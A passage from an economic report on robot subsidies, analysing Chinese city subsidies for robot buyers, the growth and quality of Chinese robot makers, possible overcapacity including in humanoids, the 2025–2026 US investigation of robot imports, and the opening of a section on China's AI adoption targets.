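| Applications for robot patents | +13.6% |
| New robot makers | +29.5% |
| Revenue of larger industrial firms | +7.8% |
| Total assets of larger industrial firms | +6.4% |
| Employment at larger industrial firms | +5.8% |
| Number of larger industrial firms | No clear change |
| New manufacturers of all kinds | −14.0% |
| New car makers and parts suppliers | −28.3% |
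| New electronics manufacturers | −36.7% |

"Larger" here means yearly revenue above 20 million yuan (about $3 million), which puts a firm roughly in the top 10 to 20%. These firms hired more people, as the Finnish grant winners did, and their revenue per worker rose by about 2%. The number of new firms fell most steeply in industries that use many robots, which fits the idea that the subsidy helped established firms keep newcomers out.

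Ma also checked whether the subsidising cities were booming in general. Neither the total number of patents nor the total number of new businesses changed significantly. A general boom is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a wider campaign to promote robotics could still explain the results.

### Nobody counted the robots

The study has no figures for how many robots each city used. Ma infers that the subsidies increased robot use from the rise in robot patents and new robot makers. Ma reasons that because most cities favoured local robots, extra demand would show up among local producers.

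This is weak evidence, because many cities, including Dongguan, were also supporting robot producers. Weighting can match the trends in two groups of cities before a subsidy, but it can't separate the effect of a buyer subsidy from that of a producer subsidy that starts at the same time. The patent and company counts can also rise without factories installing more robots, because the first comes from a search for words such as "robot" and "reducer", and the second from firms that registered industrial robots as a main business.

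The trends before the subsidies may not have matched either. In *Discussion of “How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?”*, which comments on a later version of the study with Yuxiao Hu as co-author, Su (2025) pointed out that the gap between cities that subsidised early and those that subsidised later was already growing before 2014. Ma's simplest alternative method also finds some differences between subsidised and unsubsidised cities five years before the subsidy. The weighted comparison removes most of these, and several methods give similar results for the years after the subsidy. However, they would all be wrong if something else changed in the subsidising cities when the subsidies began.

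The size of the effects suggests that something besides the subsidies also changed. In the average subsidising city, the larger industrial firms had a combined revenue of 798 billion yuan and 902,000 employees. A 7.8% increase in revenue is 62 billion yuan a year for each city, and a 5.8% increase in employment is about 52,000 jobs. China installed 156,000 robots in 2017. If the 63 cities had bought all of them, each city would have got about 2,500, worth some 0.7 billion yuan. A discount on those robots seems unlikely to have raised sales by 62 billion yuan.

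This comparison is rough, because many of the policies also paid for other automation equipment and the percentage effects may have been smaller in the biggest cities. But these two factors would have to make an enormous difference to close the gap. It seems more likely that the estimates include the effects of other policies, or growth that would have happened anyway.

The long-term estimates are even less reliable. Ma reports that the fall in new manufacturers grew from 8% in the first year to about 70% after five years. But the data on new firms end in 2019, so the five-year estimate comes from only the two cities that began paying in 2014.

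### Two firms and one subsidy

The model gives a reason why the same subsidy could help one firm and hurt another. Each firm has many tasks and gives a task to a robot if that is cheaper than using a worker. It stops automating at the point where

*γ(J) = w ÷ ((1 − τ) × r + Φ)*

Here *J* is the share of tasks that the firm has automated, and *γ(J)* is how productive a worker is compared with a robot at the last of these. *γ(J)* rises as the tasks get harder for robots. The wage is *w*, the ordinary cost of capital is *r*, and the subsidy rate is *τ*. *Φ* is the firm's extra cost of borrowing, which is high for a financially constrained firm. The subsidy reduces *r* but not *Φ*, so it cuts a constrained firm's cost by a smaller percentage.

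Suppose two furniture makers each have eleven jobs that a robot could do. The yearly labour savings from using a robot for each job would be $15,000, $14,000, $13,000, $12,000, $11,000, $9,000, $8,000, $7,000, $6,500, $5,500 and $5,000. A robot costs one firm $6,000 a year and the other $10,000, because the second firm pays more to borrow. A 20% subsidy lowers the yearly cost by $1,200 for both.

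| | Cheap credit | Expensive credit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of a robot, before and after the subsidy | $6,000, then $4,800 | $10,000, then $8,800 |
| Robots | 9, then 11 | 5, then 6 |
| Labour saved each year | $95,500, then $106,000 | $65,000, then $74,000 |
| Labour saved minus the cost of the robots | $41,500, then $53,200 | $15,000, then $21,200 |

The gap between the firms widens from four robots to five. The firm with cheap credit gains $11,700 a year, while the other gains only $6,200. If they compete for the same customers, the first can afford to cut its prices by more. Suppose competition forces each to give up $9,000 a year in lower prices. The first firm still gains $2,700 a year, but the second ends up $2,800 a year worse off, even though it took the subsidy too. A newcomer with expensive credit might decide not to open.

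The subsidy also makes the division of robots between the two firms less efficient. Together they now have 17 robots, which save $180,000 a year. The same robots would save $184,500 if one firm had nine and the other eight, so the uneven split loses $4,500 a year. Before the subsidy, the loss was $3,500, and it has grown faster than the savings.

Ma's figure for total factor productivity measures this kind of loss by comparing actual output with the most that the same workers, machines and robots could produce if they were divided ideally among firms. A fall in this figure doesn't mean that robots make the firms that use them less productive.

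The subsidy in the example still produces a net gain of $1,500, because the three extra robots save $19,500 of labour a year and cost $18,000, counting each at $6,000. (The model treats the other $4,000 as an obstacle to borrowing, not as a real use of resources.) But a subsidy for the constrained firm alone would be better. It would add one robot that saves $9,000 and costs $6,000, a net gain of $3,000, and the government would pay for six robots instead of 17. Su suggested testing such a targeted subsidy in the model, which had been used to simulate only uniform ones.

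### Does the grant make borrowing cheaper?

The result depends on the assumption that a subsidy leaves the extra cost of borrowing unchanged. Su asked whether this is right. If the city pays 20% of a robot's price, the firm needs to borrow 20% less, so its extra interest should also fall by 20%. In the example, the constrained firm's yearly cost would then drop to $8,000 instead of $8,800. It and its competitor would each buy two more robots, so the gap between them would stay at four. The loss from poor sharing would fall to $3,000 instead of rising.

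Ma's assumption fits a firm that can't pay the full price up front, since cities such as Dongguan paid only after the robot was running. It fits less well for a firm that can borrow at a high rate, because it can repay part of the loan with the grant. Even then, a firm that uses more robots would usually gain more from a discount on them, so larger firms could still gain an advantage over smaller ones. But the harm to productivity would probably be smaller.

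If the large firms with cheap credit are also the best run, their getting most of the robots does less harm. Su noted that the study doesn't show whether its larger firms were efficient, had good access to credit or were merely big. In the model, an entrepreneur's talent drifts back towards the average over time, so some of the richest owners are less talented than they once were. Su asked how much of the productivity loss comes from this.

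Ma also did not observe what interest firms paid. The model estimates their borrowing costs from the ratio of their fixed assets to their spending on wages. Firms with fewer assets tended to use less capital for each yuan of wages, even within the same narrow industry, and in the model this is because credit was expensive for them. This method puts the extra cost of using capital in 2010 at about 50% for a firm with average assets. But some firms with fewer assets may have used less capital because they made things that needed fewer machines.

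### What the model says about different subsidy rates

Ma fitted the model to Chinese industry in 2010 and then tried four subsidy rates under 2017 conditions. All changes are relative to no subsidy. The last row of the table follows from the rise in robots.

| Subsidy rate | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | +13% | +28% | +65% | +113% |
| Output | +0.3% | +0.6% | +1.2% | +1.7% |
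| Total factor productivity | −0.5% | −1.1% | −2.4% | −4.1% |
| Revenue of the top 10% of firms | +1.2% | +2.5% | +5.3% | +8.7% |
| Revenue of the bottom half | −0.6% | −1.3% | −1.7% | −3.4% |
| Welfare, counting all households equally | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.6% | −3.2% |
| Public cost per additional $40,000 robot | $17,200 | $18,200 | $20,300 | $22,600 |

Without a subsidy, expensive credit keeps average automation at only 36% of the efficient level. A 20% subsidy raises it to 58% but also increases the spread between firms by 49%. The rise in average automation matters more for welfare at low subsidy rates, while the wider spread matters more at high rates.

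Ma's results show a welfare loss at a 20% subsidy, although Ma writes that losses begin only above that rate. The break-even point must lie between 10% and 20%, and the average Chinese city subsidy, at 17.5%, may well have been above it. The worst-off households lose at every rate, even 5%, partly because wages fall (by 1.4% under a 20% subsidy) and partly because the model funds the subsidy with a tax that is the same for rich and poor.

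Lower wages also make it harder to start a firm, because people usually have to save for it out of their wages. Established owners meanwhile earn more from their capital, so poorer owners fall further behind and continue to borrow at high rates. Without this effect, a 20% subsidy would raise output by 1.6% instead of 1.2%.

The model behind these figures leaves out the benefit to neighbouring firms that learn from a robot user, which is one of the main arguments for a subsidy, so it may make the subsidies look worse than they were. As Su pointed out, it also leaves out the preference for local robots. If that preference led firms to buy worse or more expensive machines, the omission would make the subsidies look better than they were.

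The model also can't account for most of the estimated fall in new firms. If 14% fewer firms opened every year and existing ones closed at the usual rate, the number of firms would eventually fall by 14%. In the model, the number of firms falls by only 1.3% under a 20% subsidy, so expensive credit explains at most a small part of the estimated fall in new firms.

### The cost of an additional robot

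The public cost in the table's last row depends on how strongly firms respond to a lower price. With a 20% subsidy, firms buy 165 robots for every 100 they would have bought without it. The city pays a fifth of the price of all 165, so it spends about half a robot's price, or $20,300, for each of the 65 additional robots.

This is much better value than the Finnish machinery grants, which cost the government roughly the full price of each additional machine. But the Finnish figure is based on what firms actually spent, while the Chinese one comes from a model in which firms probably respond too strongly to price. China's stock of robots grew by 36% a year from 2010 to 2013, before any city subsidised buyers, while Ma assumes that robot prices fell by about 8% a year. In the model, falling prices are the only reason for this growth, but rising wages and the expansion of the car industry must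 also have contributed. If firms respond only half as strongly as in the model, a 20% subsidy adds 32.5 robots for every 100, and each additional robot costs the public about $32,600.

South Korea's tax credit cut seems to imply a far stronger response to price than the one in Ma's model. The cut raised the price of robots by only about 2% for the firms it affected, but Holtmann and colleagues estimated that installations fell by 28% compared with Japan's. With the response in Ma's model, they would have fallen by a little over 4%. If Chinese firms had responded in the same proportion as the Korean estimate implies, a 20% subsidy would have multiplied their purchases by about 40. China's yearly installations roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2022, and subsidies were only one of the reasons.

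The results differ partly because the model predicts how many robots firms will have in the long run, while the Korean study counts how many they install each year. If robots last twelve years, a country with a steady stock of 100 replaces about 33 of them in four years. If its firms decide they need only 96, they can skip four of those replacements, which cuts installations by about 12%. A modest drop in the number of robots firms want can therefore temporarily cause a proportionally much larger drop in installations.

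The Korean estimate is also very imprecise, so the two studies may not disagree. But neither is a good basis for predicting a new subsidy's effects, because one assumes that price explains everything before 2014 and the other can't isolate the effect of the tax credit.

Records of which firms bought robots would help a great deal, and Japan has some. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, studied a tax break that let firms deduct the cost of new equipment faster. Smaller firms could use some version of it throughout the 2010s, but larger ones only from January 2014 to March 2017. The researchers asked 13,000 manufacturers to look up robot purchases in their asset registers, and 1,681 replied. To check whether firms that hadn't replied were different, they sent reminders to a random half of them. The reminders brought in more replies, and the bias from missing answers seemed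 to be small.

Firms bought more robots when they were eligible for the tax break. In a separate comparison, firms that adopted robots employed more people one to three years later. Adachi and colleagues found only partial evidence that robots bought because of the tax break increased employment. Japanese firms in the survey leased robots in only about 0.6% of cases, which suggests that a leasing scheme like the one of 1980 would reach few buyers today unless it persuaded more firms to lease.

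### Subsidies to China's listed companies

Two other studies looked at what happened inside subsidised Chinese firms. They cover many kinds of subsidy, not just those for robots, but draw on much better records of who got the money. Companies listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges have had to publish their direct government subsidies since 2007. The total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018.

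*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) sorted these payments by purpose. Assistants classified 10,000 entries by hand, and a language program trained on those entries classified the rest. The category closest to a robot subsidy was industrial and equipment upgrading, which includes grants for buying machinery.

Subsidies as a whole tended to go to companies that were larger and more profitable but less productive. The recipients' total factor productivity was slightly lower afterwards than it would otherwise have been. Grants for equipment had no statistically significant effect on productivity in the year of payment or the two years after. Subsidies as a whole were associated with slightly higher employment in the same year and lower employment in the next, so some companies may have hired people temporarily to qualify.

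If a firm gets a grant for a machine it would have bought anyway, it can spend its own money on something else, so there is no reason to expect the grant to affect productivity. Branstetter and colleagues also interviewed managers and consultants, who described agents that find subsidies for companies and take a share of the money, so a manager may barely know what a subsidy was for.

The authors call their analysis largely descriptive. Governments may have given money to companies that were already in trouble, which would make the subsidies look harmful even if they weren't. Many companies gave no useful description of their subsidies, and the largest category by value was "unknown". The companies studied were listed, and listed companies are the least likely to have trouble borrowing, so the results are weak evidence about small firms.

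Branstetter and Li (2022), in *Does "Made in China 2025" Work for China?*, examined the national plan that made robots a priority. The government never published a list of the companies it supported under the plan, so they compared 718 manufacturers whose annual reports mentioned the plan by name with 939 whose reports did not, from 2011 to 2018.

Companies that mentioned the plan later received about 20% more in innovation subsidies than the others. Their research spending as a share of sales rose by 0.45 percentage points; the average for the whole sample was around 4%. The paper's abstract reports little evidence of such a rise, but its results and conclusion report one. There was no detectable gain in patents, profit margins or productivity. Total factor productivity rose by an estimated 1.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2% to +5%, so the plan may have had a useful effect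 that the study could not detect.

Companies that mentioned Made in China 2025 did not necessarily receive money from it. Only 109 of the nearly 286,000 subsidy entries with a meaningful description named the plan. When Branstetter and Li counted every company in the targeted industries as supported, rather than those that mentioned the plan, the rise in innovation subsidies was no longer significant. The plan also covered industries such as aircraft and medicines, and mostly concerned what companies made rather than which machines they bought, so its results are only indirect evidence about robot subsidies.

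### Robots can raise productivity when subsidies don't

Other Chinese research finds that robots make firms much more productive. Zhao (2025), in *Impact of the application of industrial robots in China*, used data on about 500,000 industrial firms from 2006 to 2014, and on 14 industries up to 2023. Total factor productivity was higher where an industry had more robots per worker. The effect was stronger in heavy industry and in labour-intensive industries. It was weaker in state-owned firms, which Zhao attributes to their difficulty in laying people off.

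This result is plausible in direction but not in size. According to the main estimate, one more robot per 1,000 workers in an industry makes its firms about two and a half times as productive, which is more than one robot could do for a thousand people. Zhao knew how many robots each industry had but not which firms had them, and had to divide the roughly 30% of robots with no recorded industry equally among all industries.

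To estimate the causal effect of robots, Zhao predicted Chinese robot use from robot use in the same industries in the United States, Denmark and Sweden. This helps if robot use in those countries affects Chinese firms only by encouraging them to install robots. But a new way of making cars, for example, could lead foreign factories to buy robots and also improve Chinese factories that don't have any. The estimate would then include the effect of the new method as well as the effect of the robots.

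A study by Wang, Zhou and Chiao, summarised by ITIF (2023), similarly found that Chinese manufacturers applied for more patents where robots were more common between 2003 and 2013. By contrast, *Robots and Green Total Factor Productivity* (2026) found that robots in 286 Chinese cities lowered a measure of productivity that accounts for pollution as well as output, partly because factories clustered together and investment in environmental protection fell. This doesn't contradict Zhao, because a robot can make a factory more efficient while increasing pollution in its city.

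The positive results are also compatible with the disappointing ones for subsidies. The data on individual firms in Zhao's study end in 2014, when only two cities subsidised robot buyers. Firms had therefore bought nearly all the robots in the data at full price, and robots bought at full price tend to be the most useful. In the furniture example, the first nine robots bought by the firm with cheap credit save an average of more than $10,000 a year each, but the two it buys because of the subsidy save only $5,500 and $5,000 a year.

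The exception is the firm with expensive credit, where an extra robot saves $9,000. If Chinese cities had mainly subsidised firms like that, the subsidies could have raised productivity in Ma's sense as well, but hardly any of the policies targeted such firms.

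## Robot quality, price competition and excess capacity in China, 2018 to 2026

Most of the Chinese cities that subsidised robot buyers also wanted to build up local robot makers, and the results look better for that goal than for productivity. Chinese makers now sell more than half of the industrial robots installed in China. But it is less clear how much the subsidies contributed to this, or whether China can now make more robots than customers will buy.

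### A growing share of the home market

Chinese robot makers had 17% of their home market in 2015, according to the research group ORCA, and 30% in 2020, according to IFR. Most of the rise came after 2020, with their share reaching 47% in 2023 and 57% in 2024, when they outsold foreign makers for the first time (IFR, 2025). It slipped to 55% in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*).

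These shares are based on the number of robots, not on spending. ITIF quotes an estimate that Chinese robots are 30% cheaper than European and Japanese ones. If so, Chinese makers' 55% share of robots would be only about 46% of spending, and foreign makers would still be slightly ahead. According to ORCA, Made in China 2025 set a target of an 80% domestic share by 2025. Chinese makers fell far short of that on either measure.

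Some foreign-brand robots are also made in China. ABB and Fanuc have built large robot factories in Shanghai, and Yaskawa's three Chinese plants can make 18,000 robots a year, according to ITIF. The 57% is the share of robots sold by Chinese suppliers, so the share made in China must be higher. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly treats the 57% as the share made in China.

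Chinese makers do much better in some industries than in others:

| | Chinese makers' share in 2024 | Change in robots installed, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 31% | +38% |
| Electronics | 59% | +16% |
| Food and drink | 80% | −37% |
| Metal and machinery | 85% | +44% |
| Textiles | 100% | −92% |

Chinese makers must have lost ground to foreign ones in at least one group of industries in 2025. If they had kept their 2024 share in cars, in electronics, in metal and machinery, and in all other industries taken together, their overall share would have been about 58%, higher than it actually was. Car makers, which mostly buy foreign robots, bought a record 78,900 in 2025. Those purchases do not by themselves explain the slip in the Chinese share, because metal and machinery firms, which mostly buy Chinese robots, increased their purchases even more.

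Grant-Chapman and colleagues see Chinese makers' high shares in food and textiles as an early sign that they may be opening new markets faster than their rivals. Both markets shrank sharply in 2025, which makes this less convincing. The textile market fell by 92% in one year, suggesting that a few large orders had made up most of it.

### Why the expensive parts are hard to make

Each joint of a robot arm has a servo motor, which turns quickly and reports its position, and a reducer, which slows the movement and increases its force. A controller calculates how every joint has to move. These three components make up about 70% of the cost of producing a robot, according to both ITIF and ORCA.

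Foreign companies long dominated all three. ORCA, writing after 2023, reported that foreign suppliers provided 70% of the servo motors and 85% of the high-precision reducers in Chinese-made robots. In 2024 ITIF put the Chinese share of the market for harmonic reducers, a compact type, at 25%.

Reducers are difficult to make because even slight looseness in their gears can make a robot too imprecise for delicate work. If the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint, a small error in the motor's position shrinks to a hundredth of its size at the joint, but any looseness in the last gears passes straight into the arm. If the arm is 1.5 metres long, a sixtieth of a degree of play at its base moves the tip by about 0.4 millimetres. That doesn't matter much for stacking boxes, but it could ruin the assembly of a phone.

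The gears also have to stay tight over millions of movements. A manufacturer can measure the precision of a new reducer in an afternoon, but needs years of use to show that it lasts. This gives established suppliers an advantage that a subsidy can't quickly remove. Experience matters for controllers too, because engineers improve the software partly by seeing how robots behave in factories. ORCA says that weaker control algorithms gave Chinese robots higher failure rates, and that factories mainly used the robots for work that needed little precision.

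Reliability matters most in a plant where one broken machine can stop many others. Chang'an's car factory in Chongqing has more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles and assembles a car every 60 seconds, according to Grant-Chapman and colleagues. If each of 2,000 machines failed once in 50,000 hours, and every failure stopped the line, the line would stop about once every 25 hours, or every 12.5 hours if the machines failed twice as often.

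If a car plant making 60 cars an hour lost $1,000 of profit on each, an hour's stoppage would cost it $60,000. A Chinese robot that is 30% cheaper than a $40,000 foreign one saves $12,000, so one such hour would cancel out the savings on five robots. A workshop with a single robot loses far less from a breakdown, so it can more easily accept lower reliability for a lower price. This helps explain why Chinese robot makers have only 31% of the market for robots sold to carmakers.

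Chinese makers are making progress there too. The carmaker Geely uses robots from the Chinese firm Siasun in its main welding lines, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a state-run news service. They have also bought foreign expertise. Estun, one of the makers that relied on subsidies in 2015, bought the British motion-control company Trio in 2017. ITIF reports that Estun spent 5.9% of its revenue on research in 2020, compared with 4.2% at the much larger ABB. Stieler's claim that thin margins left no money for research therefore doesn't seem to hold for the leading Chinese makers.

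According to The Wire China's *China Is Falling Behind at the Sharp End*, published in December 2025, China was good at making low- and mid-range robots, but Japanese and European makers were still ahead in advanced ones.

### What patent citations add

By August 2024 China held more than 190,000 robotics patents in force, about two-thirds of the world's total, according to state media figures that Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite. But trivial patents count the same as important ones in this total, much as simple loaders count the same as programmable robots towards a robot quota.

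Citations are a better guide to quality. If many later patents cite an invention, other inventors probably found it useful. Some researchers go further and use PageRank, the formula that Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to citations from patents that are themselves influential:

*score = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × (sum, over the citing patents, of each one's score ÷ the number of patents it cites)*

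*N* is the number of patents in the network, and *d* is normally 0.85, the value used in *From centrality to productivity* (2026), which applies the method to firms. If a patent with a score of 6 cites three others, it adds 0.85 × 6 ÷ 3, or 1.7, to the score of each. An obscure patent with a score of 1 that cites two others adds only 0.425 to each, so a citation from the influential patent adds twice as much as citations from two such obscure patents combined. Because every score depends on other scores, a computer recalculates them all until they stop changing.

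Han, Pang, Jiang and Wang used a network of patent citations to judge the quality of Chinese robot technology. They found that quality had improved in finished robots and their applications, but not in core components.

One would expect that pattern, because the subsidies rewarded local assembly regardless of who made the gears. Applications also benefit directly when more robots are in use, because each new customer gives engineers another practical problem to solve. But making a better reducer takes long experience with steel, grinding and heat treatment, and more orders for finished robots may only mean more orders for Japanese gears.

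However, patents probably measure progress in components less well. A gear maker may prefer to keep its grinding process secret, and recent patents have had little time to collect citations. Chinese components may therefore have improved even without a gain in the citation network.

This problem also appears outside robotics. *中美专利影响力研究*, a PageRank study of Chinese and American patents from 1985 to 2019, found that the number of patents in China's favoured industries surged after about 2010. The patents also became more influential, but their quality did not rise as fast as their number.

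### Was the waste worth it?

China's subsidies can be seen as the cost of building an industry. On this view, cities helped too many firms make too many similar robots, but competition drove out the worst firms and the survivors learned by producing. ITIF quotes a study that compares robots with mobile phones. Chinese phone makers first sold slightly worse phones for much less money, then used their earnings and experience to catch up.

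The other view is that Chinese industry would have produced strong robot makers anyway. Grant-Chapman and colleagues call policy crucial but say commercial reasons were arguably more important. Chinese robot makers have large customers nearby, as well as suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries. Foreign robot companies manufacturing in China had set up many of these supply chains first.

The timing fits either explanation. The Chinese share rose by 13 percentage points between 2015 and 2020, when many cities were introducing subsidies, and by 27 points in the next four years. Learning takes time, so the effect of the subsidies may have been delayed. But those four years also brought a boom in electric cars and batteries, whose makers were building new factories and needed robots.

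Demand from car makers explains a good deal of China's lead in robot use, but much less of the success of Chinese robot makers. In 2024 car makers bought about a fifth of all the industrial robots installed in China, but Chinese robot makers supplied 31% of those. Car makers therefore accounted for only about a tenth of Chinese robot makers' home sales, compared with nearly 30% for electronics firms and over a quarter for metal and machinery firms. The car industry may also have helped robot makers indirectly, if it made motors and other parts cheaper for everyone.

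The subsidies were expensive. ORCA reports that at least 21 cities and five provinces had committed $6 billion by 2019. Reuters, cited by Grant-Chapman and colleagues, reported that the government then set aside more than $20 billion for robotics around the start of 2025, some of it as loans and venture capital. At $28,000 each, the 195,000 robots that Chinese makers sold at home in 2025 would have brought in about $5.5 billion. Comparing this with the $20 billion is rough, because that sum also covers other kinds of robot and the government may get some of it back. But with sums this large, a successful industry does not by itself show that the money was well spent.

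Learning also doesn't justify a subsidy by itself. If a robot maker expects early losses to lead to lower costs and higher profits later, private investors can pay for those losses. Public money is easier to justify if competitors learn too, or if good firms can't find investors.

Records of individual makers could help separate the two explanations. If learning mattered more, a maker's costs and failure rates should have fallen as its own output grew, and makers that got early subsidised orders should have improved more than similar ones that didn't. If cheap parts and large customers mattered more, makers near big electronics or battery plants should have improved at about the same rate with or without a subsidy. Researchers would also need to include the makers that failed, because looking only at survivors would make almost any policy look good. Ma's estimate of how many extra robot makers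 opened can't separate the explanations, because it doesn't measure how many of them went on to make good robots.

Some subsidies were better designed to encourage learning than others. From 2018 Tianjin offered discounts to first-time buyers of locally made robots. Compared with a factory that already has a hundred robots, one that has never used a robot is less likely to have bought one without the discount and more likely to learn something new from it.

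Sales abroad are another useful test, because Chinese cities don't subsidise foreign buyers. In 2022 China's robot exports were worth only 36% as much as its imports, according to ITIF. Grant-Chapman and colleagues also prefer this test because domestic figures may be inflated. Factories can exaggerate their purchases to get subsidies, and start-ups their sales to impress investors.

### Can China make too many robots?

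The vice minister who warned of overcapacity in 2017 pointed out that China had more than 800 robotics companies. But the number of companies doesn't show whether they can make more than they can sell at prices that cover their costs, because it leaves out how large they are and how much of their capacity they use.

Production figures seem more relevant but are hard to interpret. According to China Daily, China's statistics bureau counted 602,700 industrial robots made in the first ten months of 2025, up 28.8% from a year earlier. The IFR counted 603,000 installed worldwide in all of 2025. Since Japan and other countries also make many robots, the Chinese figure must include either many machines that the IFR leaves out or many robots that had not been installed. A broader definition is probably the main reason, because few makers could afford to keep building robots they couldn't sell. Subtracting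 installations from official output would therefore greatly exaggerate the surplus.

Chinese makers' sales in China rose by 15% in 2025, while official figures show output rising by 28%. The difference could be due to exports, unsold robots or rapid growth in machines that only the official figure includes. Xinhua reported that the IFR expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029. If output kept growing by 28% a year, it would be about 2.7 times as large by then, while home demand would be at most 1.5 times as large. Chinese makers will have to expand more slowly or sell far more abroad.

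Falling utilisation would be much better evidence of excess capacity, provided it lasted through good years as well as bad. The Chinese market grew by 20% in 2025, so a maker whose factory was still mostly idle that year probably had too much capacity.

Low prices alone don't prove overcapacity either, because costs in China are low too. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite an estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States. If they cost $20,000 in America and $10,000 in China, an American arm that sells for $40,000 leaves $20,000 for wages, research and profit. A Chinese arm that sells for 30% less ($28,000) leaves $18,000. The Chinese maker may still be earning a good profit, especially if it pays lower wages.

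Foreign makers' sales in China rose by 27% in 2025. If Chinese makers had been selling robots below cost, their more expensive foreign competitors would probably have lost customers. This is limited evidence against below-cost selling, because foreign makers are strongest in advanced robots and a glut is more likely in simple ones.

Profits are a good test only if they exclude subsidies. If a robot costs $30,000 to make and sells for $28,000, a $3,000 subsidy turns a loss of $2,000 into a profit of $1,000. The maker can report profits for years even though its sales never cover its costs. This is a concern in an industry where subsidies once provided 40% of the profits of four listed makers.

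Grant-Chapman and colleagues describe thousands of newer robot companies competing on narrow margins, and call this competition "involutionary". Involution (*neijuan*) is the popular Chinese term for competition in which everyone works harder and cuts prices but nobody gets ahead. The Chinese government has been campaigning against it across industry.

That campaign conflicts with the subsidies for buying robots. If it raised the price of a $40,000 robot by 10%, the extra $4,000 would cancel out half of a typical city subsidy. Higher prices would also help weak robot makers survive. Mergers and closures would remove excess capacity more directly, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues see early signs of a wave of mergers. But a city that has invested in a local robot maker has a reason to keep it open.

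Overcapacity in ordinary industrial robots is plausible but not established. The warning signs are heavy subsidies, narrow margins and output that may be growing faster than demand. But Chinese makers are selling more robots each year, and the market is still growing quickly.

### Humanoid robots

The case is stronger for humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and meant to do many different jobs. In November 2025 the Chinese government said that more than 150 manufacturers were competing in this market and warned of a crowd of "highly repetitive products", according to *Does China have a robot bubble?*, a New York Times report published in The Star.

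Customers installed about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, over 80% of them in China, according to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in OODA Loop's *China dominates global humanoid robot market with over 80% of installations*. If 150 makers had equally shared the roughly 13,000 installed in China, each would have sold fewer than 90. Two start-ups, AgiBot and Unitree, led the market, so most of the others must have sold far fewer.

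Investors put more than $5 billion into humanoid start-ups in 2025, as much as in the previous five years combined. Unitree's latest basic model costs about $6,000 in China. Many humanoids cost much more, but even at $60,000 each, 16,000 of them would bring in less than $1 billion. The investors must be counting on future sales.

The main problem is finding work for the robots. Most of those installed in 2025 were for research and collecting data, although some went to factories and warehouses. Humanoids can repeat a programmed routine but have trouble when something unexpected happens. P.K. Tseng of the research firm TrendForce told the Times that without uses for the robots, companies "don't know where to sell them".

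The Chinese state is supporting both the supply of robots and the demand for them. Beijing and Guangzhou have each launched a fund of 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion) for robotics researchers and designers, and Beijing also has a programme for humanoids. In 2025 the state-owned phone company China Mobile bought $17 million worth of humanoids from Unitree, in which it owns a stake, and from AgiBot and others. Such orders can help a new product get started, but they don't show that ordinary firms want it.

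This resembles the rush into industrial robots a decade earlier, except that humanoid makers still have to create most of the demand for their products. In 2015 car and electronics factories already had uses for robot arms, so even a poor Chinese one was competing for existing demand.

It is too early to call the result overcapacity, because makers of a new product often build ahead of demand. Counterpoint expects humanoid installations to exceed 100,000 by 2027, with 72% in logistics, manufacturing and the car industry. If that happens, much of today's capacity will have been built a little early. But more public money for humanoid makers will add to the excess if factories don't want the robots.

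### The American investigation of robot imports

The US Commerce Department began investigating imports of robots and industrial machinery in September 2025, under a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds. It found that the imports threatened to impair national security. On 28 October 2026 President Trump accepted the finding but imposed no tariffs (Stan 2026, *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*). Officials must instead negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027. Trump could then impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or offer incentives for production in the United States.

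The proclamation argues that America needs these machines to build aircraft, ships and weapons, and doesn't make enough of them. It also warns of cybersecurity risks in components from "certain foreign entities", but names no country. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) adds that American production of robots and industrial equipment falls short of consumption. None of this shows that China has overcapacity, because a country can depend on imports even if every foreign factory is profitable and running at full capacity.

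Broad tariffs would also fall on allies. Japan accounted for 46% of the world's robot output in 2022, according to ITIF. The investigation also covers many other machines, including computer-controlled machining centres, presses and laser cutters, the Chinese news site ifeng reported. Finland paid its small manufacturers to buy these kinds of machines.

Critics warned that the tariffs would make equipment more expensive for the American factories Trump wants to help. A 20% tariff, if buyers paid all of it, would raise the price of a $40,000 imported robot to $48,000. If the yearly cost of a robot is 15% of its price, the robot would have to bring in $7,200 a year instead of $6,000. The American tax break for equipment would offset only a small part of the increase.

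Such a tariff would protect American robot makers much as Dongguan protected its own. In both cases a local maker could charge 20% more than an outsider without losing the customer. But Dongguan's taxpayers covered the difference, so its factories still had a reason to buy more robots. Under a tariff, American factories would pay the difference themselves and would probably buy fewer.

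## Government payments for using AI, 2020 to 2026

Firms usually rent AI by the month or get it as part of other software, so a government can't simply reuse its robot policy to subsidise AI. Accelerated depreciation, the main American subsidy for machinery, doesn't help firms that subscribe, because they can already deduct the whole fee in the year they pay it. A tax break for subscriptions has to let firms deduct more than they spend, as Singapore does for some AI spending. At a 25% tax rate, deducting a $1,000 fee twice saves $500 in tax instead of $250. The extra $250 works like a 25% discount on the fee, but only for a firm with enough profit to deduct from.

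Japan and Britain have instead paid part of the price of business software. China has set national targets for the use of AI. Germany has kept its free advice centres for small firms but let its grant for digital investment expire at the end of 2023.

### China's targets: 70% of what?

In August 2025 China's cabinet issued AI Plus, a plan to spread AI through six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation (State Council, 2025). The cabinet wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminals and intelligent agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smart terminal is a device with AI built in, such as a phone. An agent is a program that carries out a task in several steps without a person directing each step.

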